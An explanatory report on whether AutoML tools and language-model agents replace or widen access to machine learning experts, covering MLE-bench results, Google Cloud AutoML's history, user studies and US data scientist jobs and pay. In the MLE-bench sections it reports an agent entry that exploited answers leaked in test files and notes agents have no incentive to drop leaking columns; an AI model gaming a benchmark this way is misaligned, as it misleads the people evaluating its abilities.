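The differences between methods can be small on individual datasets. On TabArena's home-equity loan dataset, a model's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A random forest, an old and simple method, scored 0.791 with default settings, while AutoGluon scored 0.798 and the best tuned model scored 0.799. On another dataset, AutoGluon did worse than several methods that users could have run themselves.

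Such benchmarks usually give every method data prepared in the same standard way. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues argue that this biases the comparisons, because real projects often need features designed for the dataset. To demonstrate this, they wrote expert-level preparation code for ten Kaggle datasets. The KaggleDays winners also added dataset-specific features by hand.

### MLE-bench

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps, writing and running code. It can prepare data, invent features and try methods that nobody listed for it in advance, so it can attempt more of an expert's work than AutoGluon or Google's AutoML could.

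Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built MLE-bench to measure this. They went through 586 Kaggle contests by hand and kept 75, covering images, text, sound and tables. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of them and would need more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time to train models. An agent gets the contest's description and data and has 24 hours to produce its predictions. The benchmark then compares the agent's score with the old private leaderboard and awards the medal a team with that score would have received. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so for most contests Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data.

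The best agent in October 2024 combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a program that has the model draft solutions, fix their errors and keep improving the promising ones. It won medals in 16.9 percent of the contests with one attempt at each, and in 34.1 percent with eight. If its chance of a medal had been 16.9 percent per attempt in every contest, eight attempts would have won medals in 77 percent of them. The agent was therefore winning the same contests repeatedly and had almost no chance in many of the others.

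Scores rose quickly after that. In the table, the results up to February 2026 come from the leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench*. The later results come from three 2026 papers: *ScienceFlow*, from a Huawei laboratory; *Praxist*, by Li, Murtadha and colleagues; and *Pro² Agent*, by Chen, Peng and colleagues, from Google and Johns Hopkins University.

| Agent | Date | Contests with a medal | Conditions |
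|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | October 2024 | 16.9% | 24 hours |
| AIRA-dojo with o3 | May 2025 | 31.6% | 24 hours |
| ML-Master 2.0 | December 2025 | 56.4% | 24 hours |
| MLEvolve | February 2026 | 61.3% | 12 hours |
| Disarray | February 2026 | 77.8% | 24 hours; made use of leaked answers |
| ScienceFlow | August 2026 | 70.2% | 24 hours |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 73.3% | 24 hours for most contests, 36 for five; one run |
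| Praxist | August 2026 | 80.0% | As above; best graded attempt in each contest |
| Pro² Agent | November 2026 | 70.7% / 76.0% | 24 hours / 48 hours |

Li and colleagues obtained the highest figure, 80.0 percent, by counting the agent's solution with the best hidden test score, after excluding attempts that broke their integrity rules. An agent usually produces many candidate solutions and has to choose one to submit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) distinguishes between reporting the solution that the agent itself rated best and reporting the one with the best hidden test score. Human competitors cannot use hidden scores to choose a solution, because those scores appear only when the contest is over. The 70.7 percent that Chen and colleagues reached in 24 hours is a better guide to what an agent can do, since their system chose between solutions by testing them on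 separate validation data.

Claude Code's result is also remarkable because Claude Code is a general programming assistant, whereas most other entries are built for this kind of task.

MLE-bench, which uses old Kaggle contests as its projects, is also close to the test required by Gregory Piatetsky's definition of expert-level work. In KDnuggets' 2015 poll, about half of the voters expected software to do most expert-level data science tasks by 2025. Agents passed 50 percent on MLE-bench in December 2025. Those voters were right if a Kaggle medal counts as expert level and modelling counts as the whole job, though the second condition is much harder to accept than the first.

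### Had the agents seen the answers?

All 75 contests are public, and winners often publish their methods. A model trained on this material might reproduce a known solution instead of working one out. Chan and colleagues found some evidence for this concern when an earlier model, GPT-4, was able to reproduce rows from a famous Kaggle dataset about the Titanic.

MLE-bench tested in three ways whether GPT-4o's scores came from having seen the contests in training. It measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each contest by the probability the model gave to the words of the contest's web page and most popular discussions, and found no link between familiarity and score. It rewrote all the descriptions to hide where the problems came from, and GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed (8.4 percent, against 8.5 percent with the originals). It also compared the code of every medal-winning entry with popular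 public solutions and found no plagiarism.

These checks are reassuring about GPT-4o, but much less so about the agents of 2026. GPT-4o won so few medals that it may have been too weak to use a winning idea even if it remembered one. More discussion of the same contests could also have entered the training data of newer models. Rewriting a contest's description leaves its data unchanged, and a capable model might recognise the data. Chan and colleagues wrote that their results did not guarantee anything about future models.

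Some borrowing is legitimate, since human competitors also study past winners. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports that ML-Master 2.0 first practised on 407 Kaggle contests, excluding those in MLE-bench. An agent that remembers a certain kind of network works well on X-rays will be useful to a hospital with new X-rays, unlike one that remembers the answers to one contest.

Errors in the benchmark are a more certain source of inflated scores. OpenAI lists several contests in which the test files reveal the answers. In one, agents must predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded, and the data include a field naming the person who gave the pizza. An agent that uses this field can get a perfect score. OpenAI marks entries, including Disarray, whose developers say they exploited such leaks. OpenAI has postponed the repairs until a new version so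 that existing scores stay comparable.

A medal rate is also a crude summary. In the experiments in *MLE-World* (2026), a single task produced 17 of the 31 gold medals and nine tasks produced no medals. One agent won twice as many golds as another, but an employer would probably prefer the second, which submitted valid predictions 96 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the first.

### Live contests with agents

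Most of these doubts do not apply to a new contest, because nobody has published its solutions yet. In March 2026 a competitor from the chip company NVIDIA won a contest in Kaggle's Playground series with help from three language-model agents. The task was to predict which of a telephone company's customers were about to leave. NVIDIA reports that the agents wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry stacked 150 of the resulting models in four levels, a larger version of what AutoGluon does. The competitor guided the agents throughout and said they helped by saving time, because writing the code for each new experiment was the main step that still slowed the work (NVIDIA).

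Andrey Lukyanenko had a similar experience in a three-month contest on predicting the geology around oil and gas wells. His team came 93rd out of more than 6,000 and won a silver medal. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, he writes that agents wrote essentially all of his code, while he chose what to try and where to go next. The full title adds that the agents also failed him.

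In both contests, a person working with agents beat or nearly beat thousands of people, and it is hard to tell how well the agents would have done alone. Competitive programming suggests that agents may soon not need a human guide, at least on well-defined problems. In 2025, an OpenAI model worked for ten hours without help in the final of a contest run by the Japanese site AtCoder and came second. About a year later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder*, OpenAI's model won with 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. Writing a fast program for a stated puzzle is different from building a model on messy data, but both have a score that an agent can raise by trial and error.

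### From a medal to a job

Software can replace an expert's modelling work without winning contests, as long as it is good enough for the employer. OpenAI notes that the top and median scores differ very little in some of MLE-bench's contests. Similarly, on the loan dataset in TabArena, eight thousandths separate an untuned random forest from the best result. A lender might well care about that difference, but many firms would not notice it. For them, AutoGluon was probably good enough in 2020, even though it won no medals on average.

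Agents have made the same step cheap for harder problems. Li and colleagues recorded model costs of $38,370 for Claude Code's run through all 75 contests, about $512 per contest, and $3,054 for Praxist's, about $41 per contest. Neither figure includes the cost of graphics processors. People often spend weeks or months on a contest, and a data scientist earning $110,000 a year, the median salary among American respondents to Kaggle's survey, costs about $2,100 a week before overheads.

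This is strong evidence for part of the replacement claim. By late 2026, an employer with a clear question, clean data and an agreed way to score models could usually get a medal-standard model within a day or two without paying anyone to choose or tune it.

The pizza contest shows what can go wrong when nobody has done the rest of the job. A model that looks for the giver's name would get a perfect score on the benchmark but be useless on the forum, because a new request has no giver yet. Somebody who understands where the data come from has to notice that the column records what happened after the request, and remove it. Such mistakes get into professional work too. At least two engineers screened every contest kept in MLE-bench, and this one got through. An agent could learn to look for such columns, but a contest gives it no reason to remove them, since doing so would lower its score.

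Chan and colleagues say that the Kaggle contests in their benchmark come with clear problem statements, clean and documented data, and a fixed measure of success, while in real AI research and development, working out the data and the measure is often part of the problem. In the telephone contest of March 2026, for example, the organisers had already decided what counted as a customer leaving, which is the first decision a real telephone company has to make.

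The NVIDIA competitor's 850 experiments would once have taken several people to code, so a company that needs a fixed number of models could use a smaller team, much as Gartner's Alexander Linden predicted in 2017.

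## What became of the AutoML products and who used them

The access claim is about people whom Kaggle contests don't measure, such as shop managers, zoologists and programmers who have never trained a neural network. Testing it means finding out whether companies sold tools that those people could use, and whether those people used them.

### Cloud AutoML from 2018 to 2026

When Google launched its image service, AutoML Vision, in January 2018, customers had to ask for access. By July, when Google opened a trial version to everyone, around 18,000 customers had expressed interest, according to VentureBeat. That month Google added AutoML Natural Language, which sorts text into the customer's own categories, and AutoML Translation, which learns from the customer's existing translations.

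Li presented Cloud AutoML as a middle way between Google's ready-made models, which were easy to use but recognised only what Google had trained them on, and custom models, which took specialists to build. She wrote that anyone could now adapt a model without special knowledge of machine learning or coding. Keller Williams, an estate agency, was training a model on photographs of homes so that buyers could search for features such as granite countertops.

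AutoML Tables, for spreadsheet data, followed in April 2019. Google Cloud said the product needed "zero code", and Julie Price, a Google specialist, told an audience, "You don't have to be an ML expert," according to TechTarget. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expected it to bring a new set of users to Google's cloud. He pointed out that DataRobot, H2O.ai and several other companies already sold such tools.

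In May 2021 Google brought its machine learning services together on one platform, Vertex AI. Google had said in 2018 that anyone could build models without training, but Wiley (2021) wrote *Google Cloud unveils Vertex AI, one platform, every ML tool you need* mainly for data science and engineering teams. He still promised that people could build and run models "without requiring formal ML training", but explained that data scientists would not need to be machine learning engineers.

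The problem had changed too. Wiley wrote that data scientists were piecing separate tools together by hand and that very few models made it into daily use. Making a model easier to train didn't help customers if the model was never used. In one of his examples, data scientists at the media agency Essence created the models, and developers and data analysts then kept them up to date. This gave people outside the specialist team a part in the work, though experts still did the first and harder part.

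Google closed four of the original Cloud AutoML services in the summer of 2024, but this was mostly a change of platform, because customers could move to versions of the same services on Vertex AI. Google later closed some of those newer versions too. The dates below come from Google Cloud's notices, and its *AutoML training overview* lists what still runs.

| Kind of data | Original service closed | Position in late 2026 |
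|---|---|---|
| Images | July 31, 2024 | The newer version still trains models to classify pictures and find objects in them |
| Tables | July 24, 2024 | The newer version still trains models for classification, predicting amounts and forecasting |
| Text | August 7, 2024 | Google stopped training new models in September 2024 and closed the newer version on June 15, 2025 |
| Video | July 31, 2024 | Google closed the newer version on July 31, 2025 |
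| Translation | September 30, 2025 | Google directs users to its general translation service |

Google still advertises the surviving services as requiring "minimal effort and machine learning expertise". The customer has to prepare the training data, judge whether the model is good enough and interpret its output.

In April 2026 Google turned Vertex AI into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, on which companies build software agents out of language models. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents* (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026) advertises more than 200 ready-made models and a visual tool that needs little code. It does not mention AutoML, which Google had once presented as its way of bringing AI to every business but which had become one service among many.

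### DataRobot, H2O.ai and the DARPA programme

DataRobot and H2O.ai, two companies that specialised in AutoML, promised to handle more of the job than Google did. *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) quotes their 2020 advertising. DataRobot claimed to support every step needed to "prepare, build, deploy, monitor, and maintain" AI applications. H2O.ai said its product, Driverless AI, automated the work from building features to deploying the model.

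Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used AutoML at work, and thought these users' experience directly contradicted such claims. But the four who used platforms of this type gave them average ratings of 5 out of 5 for ease of use and 4 for completeness, meaning how much of the whole job the tool covered. Users of the big cloud companies' tools gave an average of 3 for completeness. (Xin and colleagues did not name the products, so the ratings are for a type of product and not for either company.) All four platform users still cleaned their data by hand. They were also trained practitioners, so their ratings are evidence that the platforms helped experts, but don't show how a beginner would have managed.

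DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded a more ambitious attempt. It launched its Data-Driven Discovery of Models programme (D3M) in June 2016, eleven months before Google introduced AutoML. DARPA (2016) wanted to help close the gap in data science expertise by letting non-experts construct complex models. Lippmann, Campbell and Campbell (2016), in *An Overview of the DARPA Data Driven Discovery of Models (D3M) Program*, name two major goals, which were to let specialists in other subjects create models without data scientists and to make data scientists more productive.

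According to DARPA, D3M would also develop a way for users who were not data scientists to define a modelling problem formally and then review the models the software built. Google left the problem definition to the customer. DARPA planned to use the late stages of the programme to try unsolved problems with incomplete data.

More than ten teams took part, mostly from universities. DARPA ran each team's algorithm on several previously unseen problems four or five times a year. Carnegie Mellon University reported that a group led by its researcher Saswati Ray repeatedly received top scores. Some of the resulting systems handled a wider range of data than most AutoML tools, which worked only with tables.

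Like Kaggle contests, these tests began after somebody had defined the problem. They did not test whether an epidemiologist, for example, could use the software alone to analyze hospital records, so the scores provide little evidence about whether non-experts could use it.

### Who used the tools

In 2019, many experts had barely used AutoML. Wang, Weisz and colleagues interviewed 20 data scientists at IBM for *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019), more than half of whom worked on health care. Eleven had heard of AutoML tools, and five had tried them once or twice. The researchers showed all 20 a demonstration they had built. The study is therefore mostly about what data scientists expected of AutoML. IBM, which employed the interviewees and most of the researchers, sold its own AutoML product.

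One of the five gave an AutoML tool a problem he had already solved, without cleaning the data first. The tool beat his model, and he rewrote his own code to follow its recommendation. He had not used the tool since. When asked why, he wondered whether it felt like cheating, or whether he was afraid of putting himself out of a job.

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin and colleagues spoke to people with more experience of the tools. Fourteen of their 16 participants had formal training or a research background in machine learning, and participants had worked with it for an average of five years. The next table shows how many of the 16 did each step by hand and how many automated it. Some did a step both ways, and others did not report it.

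| Step | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a business need into a goal for the model | 4 | 0 |
| Collecting data | 12 | 0 |
| Labelling data | 4 | 0 |
| Cleaning and exploring data | 15 | 3 |
| Building features | 6 | 6 |
| Choosing a model | – | 8 |
| Tuning hyperparameters | – | 11 |
| Searching for an architecture | – | 4 |
| Putting the model to work | 5 | 6 |
| Monitoring it | 2 | 2 |

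Many participants still built some models by hand to check the tool's results or correct its errors, so the dashes do not mean that people had stopped building models.

The two participants without formal training had opposite experiences. One, a programme manager in the supply chain business with a year and a half of machine learning experience, used an in-house tool to assess purchasing and risk. This person no longer had to bring in several teams of consultants, and reported that development took about a tenth of the time. This fits the access claim, although somebody had to build the tool first. The other, the chief technology officer of a small machine learning software company, had eight years' experience and so was not really a novice. AutoML slowed this person down because it offered many unfamiliar types of model, which the officer was curious about and spent a long time exploring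 by hand.

There is also some second-hand evidence of wider use. A data scientist who had worked at a bank told Xin and colleagues that anyone there who was "analytically competent" took to AutoML immediately, and that this needed proper controls.

None of this shows what share of users were beginners. Xin and colleagues recruited nine of their 16 participants through personal connections. *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), a later study of 19 people who had used AutoML at work, recruited ten of them by word of mouth and the others through company mailing lists and social media. Both studies probably missed beginners who knew nobody in the field, such as a warehouse manager who once trained a model on delivery times.

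Larger counts exist, but they cover people who were already in the profession or at least wrote code. Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering*, collected several:

- AutoML accounted for less than 2 percent of the workflows that people had uploaded to OpenML, a site for sharing datasets and results.
- In a survey of machine learning teams, 20 to 30 percent of respondents had never used AutoML, so 70 to 80 percent presumably had.
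- Another group of researchers sampled about 22,000 projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site, that used AutoML tools. The projects used them mostly to train and evaluate models.

The first two figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things. A data scientist who tried AutoML once in 2019 and has worked by hand since would count as a user in the survey, but almost everything that person uploaded to OpenML would count as work done without AutoML. Together, the figures suggest that many professionals knew the tools but fewer relied on them, though people may also have had less reason to share what a tool had made for them.

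Calefato and colleagues also surveyed 45 people and interviewed five of them about AutoML in software teams. They concluded that the tools did not live up to their name, because the tools supported some stages of the work and some team members much better than others. Data scientists got the most automation. Data engineers, who prepare the data, got less, particularly from open-source tools, which also mostly left deployment and monitoring to people.

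The documented users were therefore mostly data scientists who wanted to work faster, as Otkrist Gupta of MIT had predicted in 2017. Many beginners may have used commercial products without researchers noticing. But the companies would have had good reason to publicise this, and the customers quoted in Google's announcements were mostly executives and technical staff.

### Why people stayed involved

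The participants in Xin and colleagues' study spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80 percent of preparation tasks by hand. A tool that fully automated everything else would therefore have saved them only about half their time.

Participants found the tools useful within those limits, rating the improvement in speed at 4.1 out of 5 and the improvement in the models at 3.88. One had examined 50 models in the time colleagues working by hand took to review two or three. But another could not reproduce a tool's reported 94 percent accuracy outside the tool, spent hours trying to work out what it had built, and went back to working by hand.

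Much of the preparation depends on knowing what the records mean. One of the IBM data scientists worked with insurance claims, where an emergency room visit appears only as several separate billing codes. Someone who knows hospitals has to specify which codes make up a visit before a program can count visits. Xin and colleagues heard of a similar difficulty with columns that reveal the answer, like the giver's name in the pizza contest. One participant said the tool detected such a column only when its correlation with the answer was about 99.99 percent.

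People stayed involved even when the tool worked well, because they were responsible for the results. Six of the 16 switched to building models by hand for their most important projects, where they would have to justify every choice. One of them could see everything the software did but still would not sign off on a design full of connections that made no sense to a person. Another had to persuade sceptical colleagues, and did the extra work of building standard models to show them that the automatic one performed better.

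A better score was not always the aim. A data scientist told Wang and colleagues that hospitals preferred a model from a published paper to a more accurate new one. Other data scientists built models to learn about the data, including which factors were associated with an outcome.

Most of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed expected AutoML to improve their jobs rather than end them, but nearly all of them worked in data science and had an obvious interest in believing this. The clearest dissent came from a manager, who asked who would want to keep paying data scientists $200,000 a year to repeat the same steps. The manager expected companies to need fewer data scientists, who would do more valuable work while business staff built ordinary models. This view deserves more weight than one interview in 20 normally would, because managers decide how many people to hire.

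Xin and colleagues went further than their evidence when they called complete automation infeasible and proposed dropping the name "Auto-ML". Sixteen people's experience of the tools of 2019 and 2020 cannot establish that, and they acknowledge that fundamental breakthroughs might one day make it possible to automate the remaining human roles. Cleaning data looks easier to automate than some of the others, since it consists largely of writing code, which language-model agents now do well. Better software will not remove a bank's responsibility for whom it refuses a loan, because that is a matter of law and trust.

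### Access through pretrained models

While AutoML was spreading among experts, other people were getting access to machine learning through the pretrained models that transfer learning depends on. A programmer can also use such a model without adapting it, for example by sending it a photograph and getting back a list of what is in it.

Google's own figures suggest that its services built on pretrained models reached far more users than AutoML did. One of these services, as Google listed them in January 2018, was Dialogflow, a tool for building chatbots. A hotel's programmer, for example, types in several ways of asking for a late checkout, and the chatbot learns to recognise others. Li wrote that more than 600,000 developers were using Dialogflow by July 2018, when 18,000 customers had shown interest in AutoML Vision. The comparison is loose, because one customer can be a company with hundreds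 of developers, and Li did not explain how much a developer had to do to be counted. But these differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 to 1.

Pretrained models also did well on accuracy. Calefato and colleagues tested how well 12 AutoML tools could sort more than 10,000 messages by software developers according to the feeling they expressed. The tools could produce better models than those researchers had trained and tuned for the task, but at best they came close to adapted pretrained language models such as Google's BERT. Adapting BERT in 2023 took more time and skill than using an AutoML tool, so AutoML was still useful to people who could not do it.

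Chat-based language models removed that difficulty. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anybody who could describe a task in words could try having a model do it. The newspaper publisher Hearst, for example, had planned in 2018 to use AutoML Natural Language to sort articles under its own list of subjects, which required people to supply labelled examples for every subject, upload them, train a model and check its scores. An editor can now give a language model the list of subjects, with a line explaining each, and paste in an article, without training the model on Hearst's articles. The editor should still check the answers against some articles that people have sorted, since a fluent answer can put a story in the wrong section.

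Since September 2024, Google Cloud has told customers who want to classify text, pick out names or judge sentiment to use Gemini, its family of language models, instead of AutoML. They can write instructions for Gemini or fine-tune it on their own examples. Google also replaced AutoML for video with fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Migrate to Gemini from AutoML text* lists better performance among the main advantages. Google also had a commercial reason to promote Gemini, but it probably wouldn't have closed a service that had taken years to build if customers had preferred it.

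AutoML survived for tables and for some work with images. A model trained on a lot of English text can help every company, because English is much the same in all of them, but a table column called "status 4" may mean something only to the firm that created it. The reason AutoML survived for images is less clear, because Gemini can interpret images too. Perhaps a factory that checks the same part a million times a day is better off with a small model that does only that.

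### Pichai's forecast

Pichai forecast that hundreds of thousands of developers would be designing neural networks by sometime between May 2020 and May 2022. Whether he was right depends on what counts as designing one.

If the forecast meant that developers would obtain new architectures, it almost certainly failed. Only four of the 16 practitioners in Xin and colleagues' study used architecture search. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but at that rate it would take 800,000 active AutoML users to produce 200,000 who searched for architectures. AutoML Vision complicates the count because it used architecture search in the background, so some customers may have received a new architecture without asking for one. Even if all 18,000 interested customers received one, each would have needed about 11 developers to reach 200,000.

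If a developer only had to train some model on their own data with an AutoML tool to count, hundreds of thousands may have done so by May 2022. This is plausible because most members of machine learning teams in the survey had tried AutoML, and because the 22,000 projects on GitHub exclude the code that most companies keep private. But these figures mostly cover people who could already build models, and Pichai had talked about enabling people who could not.

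Pichai's forecast looks most accurate if it includes developers who adapted pretrained models. By Li's figure, Dialogflow alone had already passed the number he forecast in July 2018, almost two years before the earliest date he gave. In that case, he was right about the number but wrong about how it would be reached. Rachel Thomas, who argued in 2018 that most people needed to adapt existing networks, gave a better account of how access would spread.

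Most of the people who gained access after 2022 did not build networks. A zoologist could ask a language model to sort field notes instead of training a custom classifier, but the model belonged to Google, OpenAI or one of their competitors. Cloud AutoML customers had also depended on Google, because the models they trained ran on its service. Those who had trained their own text models could use them until June 15, 2025, when Google switched the service off.

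## Jobs and pay of machine learning experts since 2017

Employers in the United States had about two and a half times as many data scientists in May 2025 as in May 2021, and the typical data scientist's pay had roughly kept up with prices. This contradicts the strong claim that AutoML would leave hardly anyone needing machine learning experts. The weaker claim, that employers need fewer experts than they would have needed without automation, is much harder to test.

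### The number of data scientists

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated from a survey of employers that 105,980 people worked as data scientists in May 2021 and 192,710 in May 2023. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 262,440 for May 2025. The 2021 estimate had a standard error of 2.4 percent, or about 2,500 people, so sampling error cannot explain the increase.

The occupation is broader than machine learning. The bureau's definition includes people who apply machine learning to large datasets, but also mentions visualising and reporting findings, so an insurance analyst who mostly makes charts might count. The official classification has no category for machine learning engineers, many of whom are probably among the country's 1.7 million software developers. The closest category to AI researchers is "computer and information research scientists", which had 37,200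 people in May 2025 but also includes those who study other parts of computing.

No comparable count exists for 2017, when Google introduced AutoML. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 59,680 jobs for May 2020, but that figure combined data scientists with several smaller mathematical occupations. The 2021 figure is 78 percent higher even though it covers a narrower group. Most of the increase probably came from changes in how the bureau counted.

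Each Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate pools six surveys from three years. In its November 2018 survey, the bureau began using a new classification that made data scientists a separate occupation. The May 2020 estimate therefore combined two surveys under the old classification with four under the new one, as *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program* explains. The May 2021 estimate was the first to use only the new classification. The bureau also introduced a new estimation method that year, according to its *Technical Notes for May 2021 OEWS Estimates*.

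The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a second series for projections, which gives higher numbers because it includes the self-employed. The bureau's *Fastest growing occupations* puts the number of data scientists in 2025 at 275,600. That is more than four times the 59,680 of 2020, but much of the difference comes from switching categories, methods and series. The next table keeps the two series apart. The 2022 figure comes from *National Employment Trends*, a page of the occupational database O*NET OnLine that reproduces the bureau's numbers.

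| Series | From | To | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey | 105,980 (May 2021) | 262,440 (May 2025) | 148% |
| Employer survey, last two years only | 192,710 (May 2023) | 262,440 (May 2025) | 36% |
| Series with the self-employed | 168,900 (2022) | 275,600 (2025) | 63% |
| Series with the self-employed, projected | 275,600 (2025) | 371,000 (2035) | 34.6% |

Even in the employer survey, some of the growth may come from new job titles. A company that renames its analysts "data scientists" adds to the count without hiring anyone. The estimate for Texas rose from 5,850 in 2021 to 20,560 in 2023, which is hard to explain by hiring alone. But the number of people doing this work could have fallen since 2021 only if more than 156,000 of the data scientists in the 2025 count were people whom the bureau had missed or would have put in another occupation four years earlier.

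The same survey shows employment falling in some other occupations. According to the Daily Herald, the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025, and the number of credit authorisers, checkers and clerks fell by 26.2 percent in the three years to May 2025. Both were among 18 occupations that the bureau had singled out in 2024 in connection with AI.

But growth has slowed. The employer survey implies that the number of data scientists rose about 35 percent a year from 2021 to 2023 and about 17 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Each estimate includes answers up to two and a half years old, so the survey would understate a recent slowdown.

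The projection for 2035 is weaker evidence than the counts. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects companies to need data scientists to develop, improve and use AI and other digital tools. It projects that total employment will grow by only 3.5 percent over the same ten years. But the bureau's earlier projections for data scientists were inaccurate. In its projections for 2022 to 2032, it expected 228,200 data scientists in 2032, but it had already counted 245,900 in 2024. The bureau also says it generally adjusts its projections for new technology conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. A sudden loss of jobs to AI would therefore probably appear in the counts before the projections.

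### Pay after inflation

Median pay, which half of data scientists earn less than and half earn more than, rose from $100,910 in May 2021 to $120,230 in May 2025. Prices rose by almost exactly the same proportion. The consumer price index stood at 269.195 in May 2021, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) reported 321.465 for May 2025. The real change in median pay was therefore

(120,230 / 100,910) ÷ (321.465 / 269.195) − 1 ≈ −0.2%

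After inflation, the typical data scientist earned about as much in 2025 as in 2021. Real pay fell by about 4 percent in the first three years, to a median of $112,590 in May 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and recovered in the fourth.

The change in data scientists' pay also varied by pay level. The 2021 figures in the table are in 2025 dollars, and the 2025 figures come from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. A quarter of data scientists earn less than the 25th percentile.

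| Percentile | 2021 pay | 2021 pay in 2025 dollars | 2025 pay | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $59,430 | $70,970 | $67,240 | −5.3% |
| 25th | $77,620 | $92,690 | $85,660 | −7.6% |
| 50th (median) | $100,910 | $120,500 | $120,230 | −0.2% |
| 75th | $130,770 | $156,160 | $158,880 | +1.7% |
| 90th | $167,040 | $199,470 | $199,130 | −0.2% |

Pay fell in the lower half of the scale. This is consistent with software making routine modelling less valuable, but it could also happen without anyone taking a pay cut. A profession that more than doubles in four years takes in many beginners, and pay at the bottom falls further if firms also give the profession's job title to lower-paid analysts.

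These figures don't show how much leading AI researchers earn. The survey leaves out most bonuses, and large technology companies paid AI specialists partly in stock. Median pay for computer and information research scientists fell from $140,910 in 2024 to $140,300 in 2025. Companies could bid up the pay of a few hundred people without changing that median, since most of the 37,200 people in the category would be unaffected.

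Futurism suggested in 2017 that experts might soon stop earning premium pay. In 2025 the median data scientist still earned about 2.4 times as much as the median American worker.

### Job postings

Job postings react faster than employment because they measure new hiring. Suppose a bank has 100 data scientists, and ten leave every year. If it hires 30 one year and 15 the next, its hiring halves, but its staff still grows from 100 to 120 and then to 125. So postings can fall while the employment counts rise.

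The share of American job postings that mention AI or related terms rose from mid-2020 to early 2022, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research group of the job site Indeed. Demand for what the group calls traditional AI, including machine learning and modelling, drove the rise. The share then fell as hiring for those roles declined. It began to rise again only in mid-2023, when employers started asking for generative AI skills, and reached 4.2 percent in December 2025.

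AutoML is an unlikely cause of the decline. Google, DataRobot and others had been selling it for years while demand for machine learning skills was rising, and the tools did not change in early 2022 in a way that would explain a reversal. ChatGPT came out only that November, after the decline had started. A more ordinary explanation is that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Indeed's data fit this explanation, because technology postings that mentioned AI moved in the same direction as technology postings in general until early 2024.

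At the end of 2025, technology job postings that mentioned AI were about 45 percent above their February 2020 level, while technology postings overall were 34 percent below theirs. Burleigh (2026), in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing strong growth in demand*, reports that postings for software developers were 14 percent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 47 percent of them mentioned AI.

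Indeed also found that 45 percent of postings in data and analytics mentioned AI in December 2025, more than in any other field it examined. This does not by itself show that generative AI has transformed the work, because Indeed's search terms include "Data Science" and "Machine Learning". An advertisement for a data scientist can count as mentioning AI even if the job is the same as it was in 2017.

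The most useful figures on data scientists come from Indeed's report on the best jobs of 2026. According to Interview Query's *Indeed Data Shows Most Tech Hiring Collapsed*, the report found that postings grew 15 percent over three years and wages fell 3 percent. Interview Query serves people looking for data science jobs, so it has a reason to present the field as promising, but the fall in wages makes the field look less promising.

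That fall contrasts with the official median, which rose by about 16 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Indeed uses advertised jobs, whereas the bureau's survey covers everyone already employed, including people who have had several years of raises. If Indeed's comparison is sound, it could mean that new recruits were getting worse offers while established staff were doing better, or that employers were advertising more junior jobs or more jobs in cheaper cities.

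Figures for machine learning engineers are harder to find. According to NewsNation's *These are the 10 fastest-growing jobs in the US, LinkedIn says*, "AI engineer" came first on LinkedIn's 2026 list of the fastest-growing roles over three years. A ranking by growth rate favours job titles that hardly existed at the start, and it does not show how many AI engineers train models and how many write software around another company's models.

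### More automation and more jobs

Automation can take over part of a job while the number of people in that job grows. The number of jobs depends on two quantities that may move in opposite directions:

jobs = projects per year × hours per project ÷ hours one person works in a year

Suppose a hospital group builds ten models a year and each takes 400 hours, for a total of 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. A new tool cuts the time to 200 hours per model. If the group still wants ten models, one person can do the work. But if the time saved makes it worth predicting missed appointments, bed shortages and late deliveries too, the group might order 30 models. Those would take 6,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs, which is one more than before the tool.

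The result depends on how strongly demand responds to cost. If labour is the only cost and employers' demand follows the simple rule

projects ∝ (cost per project)^(−ε)

then the number of jobs is proportional to (hours per project)^(1−ε). The exponent ε, which economists call the price elasticity of demand, measures how strongly demand responds. When the hours halve, an ε of 1.5 gives 41 percent more jobs and an ε of 0.5 gives 29 percent fewer. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel out.

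There were good reasons in 2017 to expect a strong response. If Dean was right that millions of organisations had suitable data but no experts, much demand was unmet. The official counts also fit a spread of data science into new organisations. Companies that design computer systems employed 16 percent of data scientists in 2021 and 12 percent in 2023, so their employment of data scientists grew more slowly than employment elsewhere.

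The counts don't show that cheaper modelling caused the growth. Employers had 2.48 times as many data scientists in 2025 as in 2021. The number of projects would have grown by the same factor if each took as many hours as before, or almost fivefold if tools had halved the hours. The employment statistics are equally consistent with both cases, because nobody counts projects. Companies may have wanted more data scientists because they had more data, and the number might have reached 300,000 even if AutoML had never existed.

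A better test would track the number of data scientists at firms that adopted AutoML early and at similar firms that did not. This comparison could still mislead, because firms that buy AutoML tools are probably expanding their data work anyway.

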